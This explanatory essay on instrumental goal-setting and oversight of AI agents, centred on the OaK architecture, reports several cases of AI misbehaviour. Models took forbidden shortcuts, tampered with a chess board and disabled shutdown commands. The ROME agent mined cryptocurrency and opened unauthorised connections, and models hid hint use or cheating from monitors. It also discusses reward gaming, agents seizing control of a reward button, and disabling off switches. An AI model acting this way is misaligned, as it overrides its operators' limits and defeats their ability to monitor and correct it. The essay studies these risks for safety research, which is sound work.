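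Agents in these tests were also trying to avoid death, which is different from seeking power. *Human Values Matter* (2026) counts an action in a simulated community as power-seeking only when it aims at more than short-term survival requires, such as attacking others while already well supplied. The starving agents don't meet that standard. In a larger simulation with plenty of food, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

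The researchers explain this behavior as imitation. People write a great deal about survival, so a model trained on their writing picks up the same patterns. The agents' reproduction supports this explanation, because reproducing makes little sense as a way for an agent to stay alive but is common among living things in stories and textbooks. GPT-4o-mini agents kept having offspring although nobody had told them to, and each birth used 150 units of the parent's energy.

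### Shortcuts at work

In other experiments, researchers give language models a task and check whether they break rules to finish it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two well-known cases. In one, some models that had to beat a strong chess program tampered with the board, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models working through a series of mathematics problems sometimes disabled a command that would have shut them down, even when explicitly told not to.

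Unclear instructions may have caused much of the shutdown result, according to a follow-up analysis cited by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) in *Instrumental Choices*. Their own experiment is the most careful so far. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, such as covering a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget or saving a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or disabling the cost controls. They then changed one condition at a time.

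| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| Same, but monitored | 6 |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with talk of existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

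The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

Permission was the same in the two rows with an allowed shortcut, so the fall from 17 runs to 1 is good evidence that the shortcut's usefulness mattered. Dramatic language about the stakes made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the models were just acting out a dramatic story. They mostly tried the official route first and turned to the shortcut when they got stuck. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

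Reminding the models of the rules also reduced shortcut-taking. When the researchers reran the blocked condition, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without a reminder and in 4 of 18 with one. The models took what they needed for a task, and none of this looks like an open-ended drive to acquire more. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the people the models worked for. The tasks were short, though, so a model had little to gain from stockpiling credits for later.

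### Unrequested resource use by ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an unplanned incident during the training of ROME, a language-model agent that writes and runs code. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or a break-in, but the alarms recurred over several training runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code.

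The developers found in the logs that the agent had caused the traffic. It had tried to reach parts of the internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. The agent hadn't been asked to do any of this and didn't need to do it to complete its tasks. The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools freely during reinforcement learning.

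This cryptocurrency mining is the most striking reported case of an AI system taking resources, because nobody had set up a scenario to provoke it. Calling the mining "instrumental" is harder to justify. Training rewarded the agent for completing tasks, mostly by passing software tests. Mining wouldn't help it pass them, and it took computing power away from training. The developers don't report that episodes with mining earned more reward, or how many such episodes there were.

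Other explanations fit at least as well. Public code contains plenty of mining software and instructions for setting up remote connections, so the agent may have reproduced something it had seen. It also worked with material from many public code projects, and running a malicious package from one of them could have started a miner. The developers' finding that the agent itself made the relevant tool calls makes this less likely, but the agent could still have run such a package without knowing what it contained. Outsiders would need the logs, a comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning, and evidence of whether the behaviour became more common during training to decide between these explanations.

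### What explains the behaviour

Imitation best explains why some agents reproduced at their own expense, and suggestive instructions probably explain some of the attacks in the same simulation. Unclear tasks explain much of the resistance to shutdown, and vague rules more than tripled the number of shortcuts in the office tasks. Among language models, the strongest evidence for real instrumental reasoning is the contrast between useful and useless shortcuts.

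Even that contrast doesn't rule out imitation. People also cut corners mainly when it helps them, so a model could have learned from human text both the shortcut and when to take it. Whether the model is imitating people matters for predicting what an agent like OaK would do, because that agent would have no human text to imitate. If language models mostly copy their power-seeking from people, these studies are weak evidence about agents that learn only from experience. The hide-and-seek agents are then better evidence, and they took control of objects when doing so earned them reward.

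### A test for agents that set their own subtasks

Testing an agent that learns from scratch, without text or instructions, rules out two of the rival explanations. Suppose the tidying robot learns in a simulated flat with toys behind locked doors. The flat has more keys than doors, and it also has plastic tokens that open nothing but are as new to the robot and as hard to reach as the keys. After some months, the researchers remove all the locks and let the robot continue learning.

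| Why the robot collects keys | Spare keys | Tokens | Keys after the locks have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get at toys | Leaves them | Leaves them | Stops once its estimates catch up |
| To learn or practise | Takes them until it learns nothing more | Same | Stops when it learns nothing more |
| For their own sake | Keeps taking them | Leaves them | Keeps taking them |

The robot has to keep learning for the last column to mean anything, unlike the key-collecting agents that Langosco and colleagues tested.

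To check whether the task is badly specified, the researchers would add a key that belongs to the neighbours and vary the penalty for taking it. If the robot takes the key only when the penalty is smaller than the value of the toys behind the door, the problem is in the reward. If it still takes the key when the penalty is larger, even after plenty of experience, something other than the reward is causing the behaviour.

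To test whether inventing subtasks makes a difference, the researchers would still need three groups of robots with the same reward, experience and computing power. One group would plan with basic moves only, another would have options chosen by people, and the third would invent its own subtasks. If the second and third groups took the same number of spare keys, and more than the first, the cause would be having options, whether or not the robots invented them.

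Each group would have to be large, because robots that construct their own features may turn out quite differently from one another. Even if none of 20 robots took the spare keys, up to about 14% of such robots might still take them (at the 95% confidence level). Researchers could already run part of the experiment with Wayfarer, the Atari agent that discovers its own options, but they couldn't test planning with such options until a more complete agent exists.

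## How self-set goals could be inspected

The test with spare keys would require months and a specially built flat. Overseers of an OaK agent might learn something sooner by reading the agent's records. For each subtask, the agent has to store the feature, the bonus weight, a rule for stopping, a model of where the option leads and a measure of how useful the option has been.

### What the records would show

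The two-room experiment gives the simplest possible entry, with the hallway cell as the feature and a bonus weight of 1. The learned value of the starting cell on this subtask approaches 0.99^11, or about 0.895, which is the bonus discounted for a twelve-step trip. An accurate model of the option would predict no reward on the way and a value of 0.99^12, or about 0.886, for the hallway feature. An overseer could work out the length of the trip from the predicted feature value.

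Sutton and colleagues also drew the option's preferred move in every cell and coloured the cells where it stops. The drawing shows that the option stops at the hallway, but also at the goal if it starts close enough. Someone who knew only that the feature was "hallway" would not have known that the option can stop at the goal.

For the tidying robot, one entry might look like this (the numbers are invented):

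| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | 4,812, built from features 377 and 2,051 |
| Weight in the value function | 0.1 today, between 0 and 0.9 over the past month |
| Bonus weight | 0.9 |
| Stopping rule | Stop when that is worth at least as much as going on (usually when the feature is above 0.8) |
| Predicted reward on the way | 0 |
| Predicted outcome | Feature 4,812 close to 1 and battery 2% lower, after about 40 seconds |
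| Usefulness | Best choice in 310 of the last 10,000 planning updates, up from 12 a month ago |

An overseer could infer from this that the robot is unlikely to have learned to break a vase for the bonus, because the bonus is smaller than the penalty of 1 for breaking one. The model also predicts no penalties on the way, whereas a predicted reward of −1 would suggest that the option does damage. The robot has recently begun to rely on this skill, so it would be worth finding out what has changed in the flat.

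The model predicts only where the option ends, so the log entry also wouldn't show whether the robot goes through the neighbours' flat to get there. The list also omits any resource that is equally valuable at all times, because STOMP's rule gives such a resource no subtask. Overseers would have to look for it among the weights of the value function.

Those weights are easy to read as long as the value function is a weighted sum of features. Sutton and colleagues suggest keeping this form in larger systems and making the features richer instead. The weights would stay readable, but the features would become harder to understand.

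### Features without names

A reader can't tell from the entry what feature 4,812 represents. In the grid experiments, every feature was a known cell, but Sutton and colleagues also allow features to be the activity of units inside a neural network, and those features have no names. Feature 4,812 might be high when the robot is about to grasp a door handle or when someone's hand is near the robot's off switch, and every number in the table could be the same in both cases.

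Looking up features 377 and 2,051 may not help much, because the agent built those from other features too. If every feature combines two earlier ones, a feature ten levels up can depend on as many as 2^10 = 1,024 basic signals.

The agent itself does not need names for its abstractions. In the Alberta Plan, by Sutton and colleagues, the agent's model treats a chord on the option keyboard as an uninterpreted label and only has to learn what happens after the agent plays it. Sutton told Sequoia that no one can say in advance what the right abstractions are, because that depends on the agent's world. Javed compared these abstractions to the techniques of elite athletes, who sometimes have no name for what they do. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) likewise says that some qualities desirable in a knowledge base for people are not immediate goals for an agent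 that constructs its own knowledge.

The list also keeps changing. Suppose the robot has 10,000 subtasks and a person needs five minutes to understand each one. That comes to 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. If the agent replaces 1% of its subtasks every day at random, more than three quarters of the original ones will have gone by the time the reviewer finishes. (In practice OaK would replace the least useful ones first, so a reviewer who began with the most useful would do better.)

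Overseers could save the camera images from the moments when a feature was highest. If all of them show the gripper next to a door handle, "about to open a door" is a reasonable guess at what the feature represents. But if two things always occur together, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun, the images can't show which one the feature responds to. A stronger test is to change one thing at a time, such as by showing the robot a handle that isn't attached to a door. Overseers could also run the option in an empty flat and watch where it stops. They would have to repeat these tests periodically, because a feature can keep its number while the features it depends on change.

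### Accurate predictions that are no use

An overseer would also want to know whether the predicted outcomes in the log can be trusted. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) showed in *What's a Good Prediction?* that a useless prediction can have lower error than a useful one, so checking the error is not enough.

In one experiment, an agent was placed in a walled pen in the computer game Minecraft. The agent received an image and a signal for whether it was touching something, and learned to predict whether it could touch a wall by reaching out. It then used that prediction to learn to predict whether a wall would be in front of it after a turn, with one prediction for turning left and one for turning right.

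The first prediction depended on the image in one version and on a single constant in the other, so the agent in the second version couldn't tell one part of the pen from another. The second version predicted a wall only when the agent was already touching one, which the touch signal already indicated. It still accumulated less error than the first version because the error measure estimates how far a prediction is from the best that its own features allow, and there is very little to learn from one constant.

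The harm showed up in the predictions that depended on the touch prediction. The agent whose touch prediction was useless predicted a wall on its left even as it turned away from the wall. Its errors on these later predictions were only slightly higher than the other agent's, so measuring error hardly revealed the problem. Kearney and colleagues could see it because they had chosen what each prediction was about and the pen was simple enough for them to know the right answers. Overseers of an OaK agent often would not have chosen its predictions and would not know the right answers.

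The researchers then looked at how the agents had learned. If a prediction depends on relevant features, its weights should become large and their step sizes small, so they calculated

feature relevance = |weight| / step size

For example, dividing a weight of 0.5 by a step size of 0.01 gives 50, while dividing it by a step size of 0.25 gives 2. This measure separated the useful predictions from the useless ones at both levels. An overseer could calculate it for an OaK agent too, since *The Oak Architecture* gives every weight its own learned step size. The measure would help identify which predictions in the log have a sound basis, but not what they are about.

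### Reading goals and plans inside trained networks

Researchers have had some success finding goals inside networks that nobody designed to be readable. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to guide a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

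Three measures of how far the cheese was from the corner and from the mouse's decision point predicted whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. So the network seemed to have at least two goals, and which one it pursued depended partly on how close the cheese was.

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked through them and found 11 that tracked the cheese. When they replaced the contents of these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%.

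Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze. But moving the cheese steered the mouse better than editing all 11 channels, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they hadn't found. An overseer who disabled the 11 channels might wrongly believe the goal was gone.

Later work looked for plans. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a careless move can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played the game well without a built-in world model or planning procedure. They guessed that the agent might represent, for each square, the direction from which it would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box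 off it.

The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read these directions from the network's activity. These probes predicted the directions far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, and edited the network's activity to favour the long one. The table gives the share of 200 levels of each kind in which the edit produced the intended behaviour. The ranges cover edits at three layers.

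| Edited plan | Edits based on the probes | Random edits of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that the decoded plans guide the agent, but Bush and colleagues had to guess what to look for before they could train a probe. That is feasible in Sokoban, where hardly anything matters except where the player and boxes go. It would be much harder with a household robot that had constructed features no one had thought of.

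Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans of a similar Sokoban network without probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found that 59 directly held planned routes. For instance, a channel might be active on the squares where a box will later move right. Some channels held moves more than ten steps ahead.

When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%. Taufeeque and colleagues could not work out what 21 of the channels did, but a simple automatic labelling method supported their findings in four other networks. That is encouraging because people could never label an OaK agent's features one by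 one.

An OaK agent would make some of this work unnecessary, because it stores its subtasks separately and its models predict where each option leads. It would be harder to interpret in other ways. The Sokoban channels line up with the squares of the board, but an OaK agent's features may not correspond to anything so easy to identify. Both Sokoban networks had also finished training, whereas an OaK agent keeps learning, so a probe trained on it in March might be unreliable by June.

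A plan also differs from a goal. The Sokoban probes show where the agent plans to push a box, but not whether it would still push the box there if that no longer earned a reward.

### Judging goals from behaviour

Behavioural tests don't require access to the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal. MacDermott and colleagues proposed one of these in 2024, which measures how well a supposed goal predicts the agent's behaviour.

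Suppose a robot comes to a series of junctions with four exits each, so a random guess gives every exit a probability of 1/4. Suppose also that the theory "it is looking for keys" gives a probability of 1/2 to each exit the robot actually takes. The theory then gains log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit over random guessing at each junction, or 10 bits over ten junctions. Overseers could use an OaK agent's log to choose which goals to test. But if the keys are always next to the toys, "it is looking for toys" will score just as well, and the overseers will have to move the keys to tell the two theories apart.

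An agent may also fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed a measure in 2025 that accounts for ability. If the robot finds a key in eight of ten trials when that is the whole task, but in only four when the key is one step in a longer job, inability doesn't explain the difference. Arghal and colleagues report that this measure differs from plain performance in language models and that the results carry over from one task to another.

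Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that behaviour can reveal only a limited amount about an agent's goals, especially when the agent's beliefs about the world are wrong. A robot that keeps going to an empty cupboard may want to be in the cupboard, or it may believe there are toys inside. An agent that can tell when people are testing it might also leave a key alone only during the test.

Arghal and colleagues ran a small version of the spare-key test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, which moved through grids presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model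 took the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the half or so we would expect if it had no preference.

That is weak evidence of a drive to acquire things. The instructions explained what the key was, so the model may have taken its presence as a hint. It may also have learned from text about games that players pick up keys. Adding useless tokens, as in the proposed flat, would show whether the model treats keys differently from other things it can pick up.

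With an OaK agent, the log would make this test more informative. Suppose the robot picks up a spare key, which would look the same whether or not planning led to it. If the log shows that the planner chose the key option because it predicted more reward, the robot took the key as a means to reward, though the prediction may have been wrong. If planning gave no reason to choose the option, the overseers should look for another cause, such as practice or a habit in the main policy.

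### Subgoals written in words

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer can read that an agent plans to find a password first. But the text may leave out what influenced the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

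Written reasoning can still be very useful. OpenAI researchers found in the same year that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they also penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the percentages may no longer hold. The effect of the penalty is a more lasting concern, because any training that penalises what a model writes encourages it to write something else.

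Researchers have to look inside a model to check what it writes. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activity before and after it reasoned. They could decode a rough map of the grid it was moving through and plans several moves long from the activity before reasoning, which shifted toward the next move afterwards. The model's actions broadly matched what the probes found, but the test used a small grid that the model could see in full. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), such work on language-model agents has been limited to toy environments and static settings, and the mechanisms behind failures in realistic ones remain largely unknown.

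An OaK agent's log has the opposite weakness, which is that people may not be able to tell what its entries mean. The log can't omit a subtask that the planner relies on, because its entries are the same numbers that the planner uses.

Penalizing a subtask could also make the log less informative. Suppose the family worked out that feature 4,812 meant "key in gripper" and lowered the robot's reward whenever it used that subtask. The option for that subtask would become less useful, and OaK would eventually delete it. But if the key still helped the robot get toys, a subtask for another feature that is high when the robot holds a key would become more useful, and the family would have to find that feature as well.

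## Ways to limit the goals an agent can set itself

Designers could restrict how every subtask works, penalise side effects, change the reward, limit what the planner may choose, or control which new goals the agent takes up. Penalising only a single feature, such as feature 4,812, would achieve little if the robot could reach the same end through another. The evidence on these methods comes from simpler agents and from reasoning about OaK's design.

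### Limits on the subtask

OaK already has one limit on subgoals, because every reward-respecting subtask keeps the original reward. Sutton and colleagues introduced this rule to make planning efficient, not to make agents safe. They say it strongly constrains which options an agent can learn and leaves those more likely to be useful in planning.

As in the vase example, the rule doesn't prevent damage that the reward leaves out, and it carries that omission into every subtask. Adding a penalty only to the subtasks wouldn't fix this, because the planner could still do the damage using basic moves.

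Designers could also cap the bonus. A subtask adds (bᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ to the ordinary value of the state where the option stops. If this amount always stays below the penalty for a broken vase, the bonus alone can never pay for a vase. (It can still tip a close decision. If breaking the vase gains the robot 0.4 in real reward and the bonus adds 0.9, the total exceeds a penalty of 1.)

The cap on each bonus has to be lower than the smallest penalty that matters. If scuffing a wall costs 0.01, every bonus has to stay below 0.01, and the options will differ little from what the robot would do anyway. In the two-room experiment, even a bonus weight of 0.1 slowed the later stages of planning.

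Bounding the feature keeps the robot from waiting to collect 99 or 9,999 coins. If the feature stops rising at ten coins, an eleventh adds nothing to the bonus, so the option ends at ten with either discount factor. But a robot rewarded for income does better if it can tell ten coins from a hundred, so OaK's ranking would favour any new feature that distinguishes them. Bounding every feature doesn't solve this, because several bounded features can together represent a large amount, just as four digits can count to 9,999 although none goes above 9.

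A time limit instead restricts how long a badly set bonus can mislead the robot. If every option has to stop after 100 steps, the planner, which ignores the bonus, chooses again at least that often. The planner could also reconsider at every step. The original 1999 paper on options proved that dropping an option as soon as something better is available never lowers the expected reward, provided the value estimates are correct.

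Neither version limits the planner itself. If its goal is 9,999 coins, it can choose about a hundred short options in a row. A strict time limit also rules out long skills, which are a large part of the reason to use options.

Finally, designers could bar certain features, such as one that tracks money. The agent can get around this by constructing a similar feature, so withholding the data or the access is safer. A robot without the password to the family's bank account can't spend from it, whatever features it has constructed. Engineers already limit access for language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one guard that gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and another that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

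These safeguards work even if no one understands the agent's goals, but someone has to know which kinds of access are dangerous. In hide-and-seek, for example, agents that were allowed to climb and to move boxes unexpectedly combined the two abilities to ride on the boxes.

### Penalising side effects

Agents can take unauthorised actions, such as changing the wrong item, even when they achieve the user's goal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026), a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, reports that 11 leading language models took such actions in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal.

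Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that needs no such list, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

reward with penalty = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

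Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then acted as well as possible toward that goal. "Nothing" means standing still for a step, and λ sets how strict the penalty is. The auxiliary goals can be random because a broken machine or a blocked door makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including those the designers forgot to specify.

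Suppose the tidying robot has three auxiliary goals: to be in the garage, at its dock, and by the window. The garage is locked.

| Action | Garage | Dock | Window | Change ÷ total of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Pick up a toy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Push the sofa in front of the dock | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Pick up the garage key | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

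When λ is 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, moving the sofa and taking the key each reduce the robot's reward by 0.27. The robot would still take the key to get a toy worth 1, but it wouldn't take the key just because it might be useful later.

Penalising gains in ability matters because an agent that prevents itself from being switched off can do more than it could have done otherwise. A penalty that covers only losses would not apply in this case.

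Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In three, the agent could do harm on the way to its goal by wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. The other two tested whether the penalty created bad incentives, such as to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to cancel the change. The full version of AUP behaved well in all five, but a version that penalised only losses disabled its off switch.

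A version that couldn't plan ahead also disabled its off switch. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it immediately counts as only a small change. In a simplified case with the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the unscaled penalty is 1 when it should be 250. Comparing the results of acting with the results of doing nothing for several steps fixes this, but it requires a model. An OaK agent could make this comparison because it already learns models.

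*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) next tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Agents earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, while a hidden score measured how much they disturbed green patterns. AUP used only one auxiliary goal, generated by a small network trained on random play. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

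| Task | Damage to green patterns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a method that was given no information about green patterns, but the damage tended to increase as the agents trained on more levels. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They also point out that AUP doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training. That limitation would always apply to an OaK agent, because it never stops training.

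*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) later addressed some of the practical problems. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers and automatically adjusts λ to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen level.

The conflict between AUP and an agent that is supposed to gain abilities is harder to resolve. AUP doesn't penalise learning itself, because it compares two actions using the same estimates. Practising on a lock changes what the robot knows but may leave the flat as it was, so the penalty is small. But learning does affect later penalties, because in practice AUP uses learned estimates. A robot that can't use keys estimates that it will do equally well with or without one, so it gets no penalty for taking the garage key. Once it has learned to unlock doors, the penalty for taking the same key is 0.27.

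The penalty therefore grows with the robot's skill, which helps if the worry is that the robot will hoard keys. But the penalty also applies to anything else that opens up new possibilities, including the doors an OaK agent has to go through to find its next features. A λ that prevents hoarding might also stop much of the exploration the architecture depends on.

A penalty that counts only losses would avoid the conflict, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) defines its penalty this way. But this penalty brings back the problem with the off switch, at least if nothing else protects the switch.

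A more promising approach for OaK may be to limit what each skill disturbs without limiting how many skills the agent can learn. In *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), each skill has target variables, and the agent loses reward for changing any others. The robot could learn to open the kitchen door while leaving the vase, the keys and the sofa where they were.

However, this method needs a list of variables, and it counts any difference from the starting state, including differences the agent didn't cause. In SafeLife, for example, a simple penalty for changes from the starting state prevented a lot of damage in a static world, but when new cells kept appearing at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

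AUP has another weakness that better settings won't fix. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes, it protects only the agent's own options. If a robot leaves a box where it blocks a wheelchair but not the robot, the penalty may be zero. Rewards for human empowerment cover this case but have the difficulties already described.

An OaK agent's own subtasks could supply the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues suggest using value functions from tasks the agent has already learned, such as handling vases or cleaning, and an OaK agent has a value function for every subtask. But it also deletes subtasks, and if the robot deleted its last one involving vases, it might no longer be penalized for breaking a vase.

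### A reward that people can adjust

Each subtask's reward includes the main reward, so improving the main reward would improve every subtask. Silver and Sutton propose computing the main reward with a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with its user and the world as input. The network would combine measurements according to the user's goal, such as heart rate and steps taken for fitness. The user's reports of how satisfied they are would then adjust how the network combines them.

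The system learns at two levels. The agent maximises the current reward, while a second process adjusts that reward to make the user more satisfied. The reward is based mostly on measurements, so people need to give only a little feedback. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits loopholes in them.

In an OaK agent, a correction to the reward would eventually spread to every subtask, just as a flaw would. The agent would first have to relearn its options and their models, and until then it would keep some behavior it learned from the old reward.

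Byrnes's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a capable agent could exploit any of these measurements. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. An agent given five years to teach someone Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, in case it needed to hire tutors or bribe the examiner. If the user's satisfaction counts towards the reward, the agent has a reason to pressure the user into sounding satisfied.

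The strongest defence is the second level of learning, because someone will presumably notice the paint shaker and the reward will then change. Byrnes imagines a system that can adjust the weights on 100 measurements, and argues that this doesn't help if every possible setting would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible.

That answer is convincing for an agent that can already resist correction, but less so for one that can't. A reward that would be disastrous if an agent pursued it to the limit may do little harm if people revise it after a week.

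How well revision works depends on how often people notice the cheating. Suppose the paint shaker earns the agent 3 more units of reward a day than honest coaching, and being discovered loses it 100 units. Cheating then earns more reward on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 3% a day. Above 3%, the agent learns not to cheat in this way, but it could also learn to hide the cheating better. Byrnes makes the same point in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) about a penalty for lying, which in practice is a penalty for getting caught.

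One reader of Byrnes's first essay argued, more hopefully, that gaming the reward makes an agent less useful as well as less safe. For example, an AI that does research and gets reward for papers that look good but are wrong produces little useful research. Companies might therefore have to solve a good part of the problem before their agents became very capable.

Byrnes replied that owners could wait to press a reward button until they were sure of the result, for example after the agent's earnings had sat in their bank account and passed checks. The agent would then have to do the job properly, and it would be profitable. But it would also want control of the button and would take it once it could.

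Byrnes's argument is stronger than the reader's for jobs whose results people can eventually check. Waiting for those checks makes rewards rare, so the method requires an agent that can plan over long periods with little feedback. Options are meant to provide that ability, so success with OaK would make Byrnes's scenario more feasible. The reader's argument is more convincing for work that people can't judge even afterwards, and Byrnes agrees that the button wouldn't be enough to get good alignment research.

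Designers could also reward the agent only for results in the next hour. This would weaken its reasons to gather resources that it would only use later. Byrnes accepts that the restriction might help but objects that it gives up long-term planning, which Silver and Sutton regard as a main attraction of such agents.

Byrnes concludes that researchers should study reward functions in their own right. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. Byrnes suggests starting with the human brain, whose built-in rewards make most people care about others at least some of the time, though nobody knows in detail how.

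The companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, suggests that most artificial rewards depend only on what an agent visibly does, while people can feel pride or guilt about something nobody else knows. A reward that responded to the agent's thoughts might discourage it from planning to deceive, and not just from deceptions that fail. In OaK, such a reward could use the agent's records of its subtasks and plans. As with feature 4,812, the danger is that the agent may keep whichever plans the reward fails to detect.

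Byrnes also considers freezing an agent's desires before it learns to exploit mistakes in the reward. He thinks the simplest version, stopping all learning that changes those desires at a set time, is too crude to work. That version would also conflict with the Alberta Plan, in which the agent learns at every step.

### Fixed costs and guardrails

Yann LeCun proposes keeping part of an agent's motivation fixed. In the design described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the agent minimises cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. Engineers hard-wire an "intrinsic cost", which measures immediate discomfort such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. A "critic" learns to predict future costs, much as a value function predicts reward.

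LeCun has since put more emphasis on guardrails, fixed objectives that a plan has to satisfy in addition to its task. In a slide, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared AI safety to aircraft safety, which came from careful engineering and regulation.

Guardrails would suit an OaK agent in one respect. They apply when the planner chooses an option, so the planner rejects any option it predicts will break a rule, no matter how the agent came up with the subtask or how large the subtask's bonus was.

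A rule against entering the neighbours' flat restricts the route an agent takes, but OaK's option models leave out the route. *Reward Function Design* gives a more serious example. A plan in which people remain in control throughout is very different from one in which they end up in control, because an agent could carry out the second by taking over now and handing control back later.

General value functions could cover the route, because they can predict the total of any quantity along it. For each option, the agent could learn to predict how many steps it would spend in the neighbours' flat. With 20 such rules and 10,000 options, the agent would need 200,000 extra predictions, which is a lot but not obviously too many. However, each prediction would need enough experience to be accurate, and the robot should not gain that experience by entering the flat.

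When LeCun set out the architecture in 2022, Byrnes replied that making a cost permanent doesn't make it the right cost. The costs LeCun suggested included hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that dislikes running low on power, for example, has a reason to secure its own supply in case people fail to recharge it.

LeCun also suggested costs that fall when nearby people are happy. In Byrnes's reading, a network trained on examples labelled by people would have to recognise happiness in camera images. That network might give an excellent score to people strapped into beds on a morphine drip, thanking the machine.

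Planning makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one forbidden plan in 10,000. If a planner considers a million forbidden plans, about 100 will get through, and the planner will choose one of them if its predicted reward is higher than that of any permitted plan. The better the planner is at finding unusual solutions, the more often it will find forbidden plans that the guardrail passes.

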